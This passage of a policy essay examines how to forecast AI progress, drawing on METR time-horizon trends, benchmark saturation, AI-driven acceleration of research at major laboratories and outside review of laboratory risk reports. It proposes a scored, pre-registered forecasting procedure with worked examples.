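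Some well-informed people had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga (2026). The company had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

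Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much human research would have to speed up for the pace of AI progress to double. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up only the researchers' work by a factor of 4 just doubles the output. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that human research would have to speed up four- to ninefold, or around tenfold once the easier ideas have been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is consistent with a doubling, though people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them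 up.

Her naive extrapolation from a compounding speed-up leads to superintelligence within a year. It rests on one company, one year and a range that starts at 1.3, so it deserves much more caution than the time-horizon trend. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but he is less sure that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. The speed-up so far rules out the view that a shortage of computing power prevents any large gain from extra research labour, though a shortage could still limit gains later.

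In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and Argon scored above the trend. Google attributed that score to more computing power and investment.

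A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His account may just be more enthusiastic than the safety report's. Both could also be true if good ideas are getting harder to find, because a laboratory may then need a growing contribution from AI to keep its old pace. The difference from Anthropic could also be real, since the two companies may use AI differently and each measures progress with its own index.

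Independent data partly support a faster pace. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where laboratories can train models more easily because computers can check the answers. It warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

The growth rate of total revenue can rise even when each company grows at a constant rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the growth of leading AI companies' revenue at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times early in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies start with revenues of 85 and 15 and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their total revenue grows 4.5-fold in the first year and 5.7-fold in the second, only because the faster company makes up a larger share of it.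 Extrapolating the total's latest growth rate would be safe only if the faster company could keep growing tenfold a year at a much larger size.

### Saturated tests and real plateaus

A test score can stop rising because the models have stopped improving or because few questions remain for them to get right. The second case is called saturation, and on a chart the two look alike. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly triple every six months:

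| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Score | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

The gains shrink from 25 points to 3 even though the underlying improvement stays constant. FrontierMath scores are at 94%, so they can rise by at most 6 more points, and a chart of them in 2027 can't show whether models are still getting better at mathematics.

Scores on some tests flatten well below 100% because part of the answer key is wrong. SWE-bench Verified may be one of these tests. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, but Epoch AI cites error rates of only 5–10% and found that various models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, so faulty questions can't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling and said it might be due to chance. Progress continued on most other tests, so it would have been rash to infer a general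 slowdown from this one.

Tests that are too hard also hide progress. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that score of zero could mean the models were nearly good enough or nowhere close. Only a test with intermediate grades, or repeated attempts over time, would show which.

A real plateau would show up as little progress by successive models on several new tests that had plenty of sound but unsolved questions. There would still be a problem with units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "improving exponentially" and "hitting the wall" both need a scale on which each step represents the same amount of ability, and that no such scale exists for AI. This objection applies at least partly to time horizons. Cotra points out that people can often divide a month-long project into pieces of a few days, so doubling the horizon from 100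 to 200 hours may take a smaller improvement than doubling it from one hour to two. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without an equally large gain in ability.

Statements about a particular test avoid this problem, since anyone can check whether models passed 50% by a given date. But the tests have to remain difficult for the models, and that is taking more and more work. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, and at the current pace the longest horizon would double from 32 to 64 hours in under four months.

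## How to make an AI forecast that guards against the error

A forecaster who wants to avoid predicting an AI slowdown too early has to make the important decisions before the results come in, because it is easy to excuse almost any miss afterwards. The steps below are for a government body or a laboratory that publishes a yearly forecast of AI progress. Some have been tried in other fields, and others are only proposals.

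### The procedure

1. Choose a measure that models can't max out during the forecast period. FrontierMath, with scores already at 94%, would be a poor choice for 2027. If the measure is too easy, successive models will bunch together near the top. Forecast at least one other measure too, preferably of messier work. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, independent trends in computing power, test scores and task length can serve as checks on one another.

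2. Publish a no-change forecast and a trend-continuation forecast beside the official one, so that readers can see how much of a slowdown the official figure contains. AI progress has recently sped up, so show both the long-run trend and the latest one. A body that keeps predicting slowdowns too early will lose to trend continuation in edition after edition.

3. If the official forecast is below the latest trend, name a cause, a date and an early sign that the slowdown has begun. Readers can then tell when the reason has expired. The usual symptom of failure is a date that moves back a year in every edition while the cause stays the same. A forecast of faster progress needs a cause too.

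4. Keep policy scenarios apart from the forecast. The forecast should allow for the laws that the forecaster expects governments to pass or let lapse, and separate scenarios can show what a particular law would do. This step has failed if the body answers complaints about a miss by saying that the figure was never a forecast.

5. Give probabilities for slower, unchanged and faster progress, and define each of them in numbers. Without such figures, nobody can score a set of scenarios like the OECD's. If the probabilities are sound, outcomes that the body rated at 30% will happen about 30% of the time. If they are biased, the outcomes will keep landing on the same side.

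6. Archive every vintage, with its data, its assumptions and the model's output before anyone adjusted it. The outcome data need archiving as well. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although it had measured mostly the same models. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% without any change to GPT-5. METR published the data for both versions, so anyone can trace the difference. A body without such an archive will be unable to reproduce its own old figures.

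7. Have outsiders score the forecast on a date set in advance, by criteria that the forecaster can't change. In September 2026, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that by its own measurements it had met its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's definition covers AI that people direct on clearly specified research problems, some of which would occupy a skilled researcher for several days. Two months later OpenAI reported that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Both statements can be true, because the goal never included a success rate. An outside scorer would have had to ask for one.

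8. Decide in advance what would force a revision. For example, if two yearly results in a row land above the body's 80% range, it must change a core assumption or explain why it hasn't. A sound 80% range leaves 10% on each side, so if the two misses were independent, this would happen by chance only once in a hundred times. Requiring two results also guards against overreacting to a single noisy one, as Cotra seems to have done in March. If the results pass the trigger and the next edition keeps its assumption without comment, the rule has failed.

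### Which steps have evidence behind them

The comparison with simple benchmarks has the best support. It showed that official population projections were worth using, and that CBO's 2013 forecast of interest rates was much worse than assuming no change. The archive doesn't affect accuracy by itself, but the comparison requires it.

The main evidence for separating policy from the forecast is the EIA's reissued wind projection, where the rule about expiring laws accounted for almost the whole error. Asking for a cause and a date fits what happened in solar power in 2026, when some of the forecasters who foresaw the fall in installations could point to a Chinese reform already in force. One fall is not enough to show how often asking for a cause and a date would work.

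The other steps are mostly proposals. Probabilities help only if the forecaster is honest about the uncertainty, and most methods for forecasting completed fertility gave ranges that were much too narrow. Outside reviewers have found real faults in laboratories' reports on AI, but this doesn't show that outside review makes the next forecast more accurate. Revision triggers are the least tested. The OBR barely changed its productivity assumption for eight years while publishing audits, which suggests that audits alone are not enough.

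### A worked forecast for November 2027

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours and the latest doubling time at 3.6 months. A body forecasting the time horizon a year later can start with simple calculations.

| Forecast for November 2027 | Doubling time | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 27 hours |
| Long-run trend | 7 months | 89 hours |
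| Midpoint of the two trends | 4.8 months | 155 hours |
| Latest trend | 3.6 months | 272 hours |

The midpoint, 155 hours, is on a logarithmic scale, so 155 is the same multiple of 89 as 272 is of 155. Like Todd's halfway forecasts, it implies an immediate slowdown, here from a doubling every 3.6 months to one every 4.8, even though it looks like a neutral compromise. A body that publishes 155 hours should explain why it is forecasting that slowdown.

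Even the long-run trend now leads to much earlier dates than it used to, because it starts from a higher level. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, extended the seven-month trend and expected the time horizon to pass a month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. From 27 hours, the same pace gets there in mid-2028, and the latest pace gets there in September 2027. (The tasks have changed since 2025, so the comparison is rough.)

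The forecast also depends on the period used to calculate the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's figures from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the period of shorter horizons may overstate how fast models can progress through the longer ones, so the body should also calculate the trend using only horizons above half an hour.

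A fair way to score these forecasts is to count the error in doublings. An error of +1 means the forecast was twice the outcome, and −1 means it was half. The last column of the table assumes that progress speeds up to a doubling every three months.

| Forecast | Outcome 27 hours | Outcome 89 hours | Outcome 272 hours | Outcome 432 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |
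| Long-run trend | +1.7 | 0 | −1.6 | −2.3 |
| Midpoint | +2.5 | +0.8 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| Latest trend | +3.3 | +1.6 | 0 | −0.7 |

Measuring errors in percentages would make forecasts that are too high look much worse than forecasts that are too low. If progress halts, the latest-trend forecast is about 900% too high, but if the trend continues, the no-change forecast is only 90% too low, even though each is wrong by a factor of ten. A forecasting body whose critics used percentages would therefore have a good reason to forecast low.

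Measurement error could easily decide which forecast wins. The 2.3-fold shift that ErnestScribbler considered possible is 1.2 doublings, more than the distance from the midpoint to either trend. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successful ones would raise horizons by 28–47%. If METR switched to that method in 2027, the trend would appear to speed up even if the models had not improved. The scorer should then remeasure the best model of November 2026 by the new method and score the growth between the two models. METR doesn't promise to measure every model, so the body should also name a substitute measure in advance.

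### Assigning and revising the probabilities

The body could define unchanged progress as a doubling time of 3 to 4.5 months, which would put the November 2027 time horizon between 170 and 430 hours. The table compares the Brier scores of two invented forecasters, one undecided and one confident that progress will slow. To calculate the score, each outcome is given a value of 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't, and the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities are added up. Lower scores are better, and giving each of the four outcomes 25% always scores 0.75.

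| Time horizon in November 2027 | Undecided forecaster | Her score if it happens | Confident forecaster | His score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near halt: below 50 hours | 10% | 1.10 | 10% | 1.33 |
| Slower: 50–170 hours | 30% | 0.70 | 70% | 0.13 |
| Unchanged: 170–430 hours | 40% | 0.50 | 15% | 1.23 |
| Faster: above 430 hours | 20% | 0.90 | 5% | 1.43 |

The confident forecaster does very well if the slowdown comes. If he repeats the forecast every year and progress continues, his score averages 1.23, which is worse than he would have got by guessing at random. Neither forecaster can improve their expected score by publishing probabilities that differ from what they believe.

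The undecided forecaster bases her 10% for a near halt on METR's trend, which goes back about seven years without a halt. Adding one imaginary year with a halt and one without, a correction that goes back to the mathematician Laplace, gives one in nine. She bases the rest of her forecast on judgement. She leans towards slower progress because the seven-month pace lasted much longer than the latest one, but not very far, because there are signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Her median is a little over 200 hours. A body that publishes a median of 155 hours is giving slower progress a probability above 50%, perhaps without realising it.

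Suppose METR's longest reading in May 2027 is about 50 hours, when the latest trend would have reached 86 hours and the long-run trend 49. Allowing for noise, the undecided forecaster estimates that the chance of such a reading is 20% if progress nearly halts, 50% if it slows, 15% if it continues unchanged and 5% if it speeds up. She multiplies each figure by her earlier probability for that outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Her new probabilities are 8% for a near halt, 63% for slower progress, 25% for unchanged and 4% for faster. She can now publish a central forecast of slower progress without having found a cause, because she is only extending a slowdown that is already in the data.

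### Reasons a slowdown could come

For computing power, there is a model that turns the cause into a number. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that a model's time horizon depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need computing power. If the supply grows more slowly, both sources of progress slow down in proportion:

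future growth in time horizon = past growth in time horizon × (future growth in computing power / past growth in computing power)

If growth in computing power, measured in doublings per year, halved today, the time horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2 months, and the time horizon in November 2027 would be 86 hours instead of 272. So a body that wants to justify the long-run figure of 89 hours by slower growth in computing power has to show that this growth is about to halve.

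Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing power grows at about the old rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The slowdown delayed the predicted arrival of a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80%. This is a good reason to forecast a change in trend because it has a specific date and size, but it comes too late to change a forecast for November 2027.

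The formula also fits recent events poorly. In two families of open models that differed mainly in size, the time horizon rose with training compute much as the formula requires, although the rise levelled off somewhat among the largest. But horizons have since started growing about twice as fast, even though growth in computing power, as Davidson notes, has not accelerated. Whitfill and colleagues had assumed that research labour did not limit progress, and AI now seems to be supplying a lot of that labour. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power could still matter, for example because some of the best methods may work only at a larger scale than laboratories can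 afford to test.

The table proposes what a forecaster should ask for before accepting each cause.

| Cause | Evidence that would justify forecasting a slowdown | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip orders and building plans that imply slower growth from a known date | New leading models use little more training compute than the previous ones |
| Electricity | Named data centres that will lack power on their opening dates, with no spare capacity elsewhere | Chips sit idle after delivery |
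| Money | Cuts to spending that companies had already committed to | Laboratories cancel orders or postpone large training runs |
| Training data | Smaller gains from the same increase in computing power, at several laboratories | Laboratories pay much more for data without better results |
| Regulation | A law that limits training and has a starting date | Laboratories postpone or move training runs |
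| Tasks that are hard to score | Several new models in a row that improve on checkable tasks but not on messy ones | The gap between the two kinds of task widens |

Shortages of electricity and money slow AI progress mainly by limiting computing power, so a forecaster who lowers the forecast separately for all three will count the same slowdown more than once. The effects are also delayed, because chips a company ordered last year can still train next year's models even if investors have lost interest.

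Regulation offers the clearest date, as China's solar reform did, but the forecaster has to check what the law restricts. METR's published time horizons cover public models, so a law that delayed releases would flatten the published trend while laboratories kept improving unreleased models.

Some tasks are already proving hard to score. Reinforcement learning works less well when a computer can't check the answers, and Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

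These results show that models perform poorly on messy work, not that they are improving slowly at it. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving about as quickly on messier tasks as on tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau. Some later evidence suggests a difference in pace. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools, though it had too little earlier data to be sure. For now, this evidence supports a separate, lower forecast for messy work, but does little to justify forecasting a slowdown on checkable tasks.

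### Governments and laboratories

Government forecasters work for ministries that have already made commitments. One that has promised growth from AI will prefer a forecast of fast progress, while one that has put off legislation will prefer a forecast of slow progress. The forecasters also depend on companies for data about unreleased models. The best protection is probably to let statisticians outside the ministry publish the forecast on a fixed date, before ministers announce any policy based on it. The government could also require each large laboratory to report a few standard figures, such as the computing power used in its latest training run and its best unreleased model's results on agreed tests.

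Laboratories have far better data and stronger reasons to slant what they publish. A forecast of fast progress attracts investors and staff, while a forecast of slow progress can help a company avoid regulation or the precautions in its own safety policy. The most detailed public case concerns Anthropic, whose public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

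The wording mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. None of this proves bad faith. An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, and the public knows about the private version only because Anthropic showed it to METR and let METR write about it. Still, a forecaster with a threshold to stay under should not be the only one to judge whether its estimate is below it.

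METR has shown that it will disagree with a company that gives it access. In May 2026, it judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

For the later assessment, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data about released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the test scores, and that the figure dropped to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from narrowing that range themselves. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings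 depended on them. That is a valuable minimum because it lets readers tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

A laboratory that wants to keep its forecasts secret could still have them scored. It could give an outside evaluator a sealed forecast of its next models' test results, and a year later the evaluator could publish only the signed errors, beside those of the two benchmarks. Rivals would learn how good the laboratory is at forecasting but very little about its methods. This proposal would work only if the laboratory had to submit every forecast, including the bad ones.

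OpenAI has disclosed more. Its November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), covers its use of agents, the number of experiments its researchers run and its models' scores on a capability index. These figures are more useful to a forecaster than a redacted conclusion, although OpenAI still chose what to measure.

### Hype, races and the opposite error

One objection to publishing trend forecasts is that they feed hype and encourage companies and governments to race. A forecast of 272 hours could attract investment that helps to make it come true. A table of probabilities and past errors makes a poorer advertisement than a single date, so the procedure reduces the problem a little but doesn't remove it. But a deliberately low forecast would give schools, regulators and security agencies less time to prepare, and it would hardly mislead the laboratories, which have their own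 data. Forecasts of rapid progress can also support the case for restraint. Brinsa notes that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was increasingly building its successors and called on the industry to slow down.

The other objection is that safeguards against forecasting a slowdown too early will produce forecasts that are too high. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this has already happened. He used an index of test scores to estimate METR-style time horizons at 80% success, then compared them with the horizons OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. For the same models, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend.

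Part of that gap probably arises because METR's human times come from people with little background knowledge of the task, whereas a company's researchers know their own systems well. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. If the same ratio applied at OpenAI, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about two- to sevenfold. The slower growth is more troubling for anyone who relies on METR's trend, but the data cover only four months at one company. That is a good reason to forecast internal work separately and see whether the difference lasts.

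Naam's broader worry is fair, because the procedure requires anyone who predicts a slowdown to name a cause, and real slowdowns sometimes begin before anyone can explain them, as happened when British road traffic levelled off. In such cases, the main protection is that the forecaster can update her probabilities without knowing the cause. If AI progress stopped today and METR's reading in May 2027 were still 27 hours, the undecided forecaster might consider that reading 60% likely if progress had nearly halted, 15% if it had slowed, 3% if its pace had not changed and 1% if it had sped up. Her probability of a near halt would then rise from 10% to about 50% within six months.
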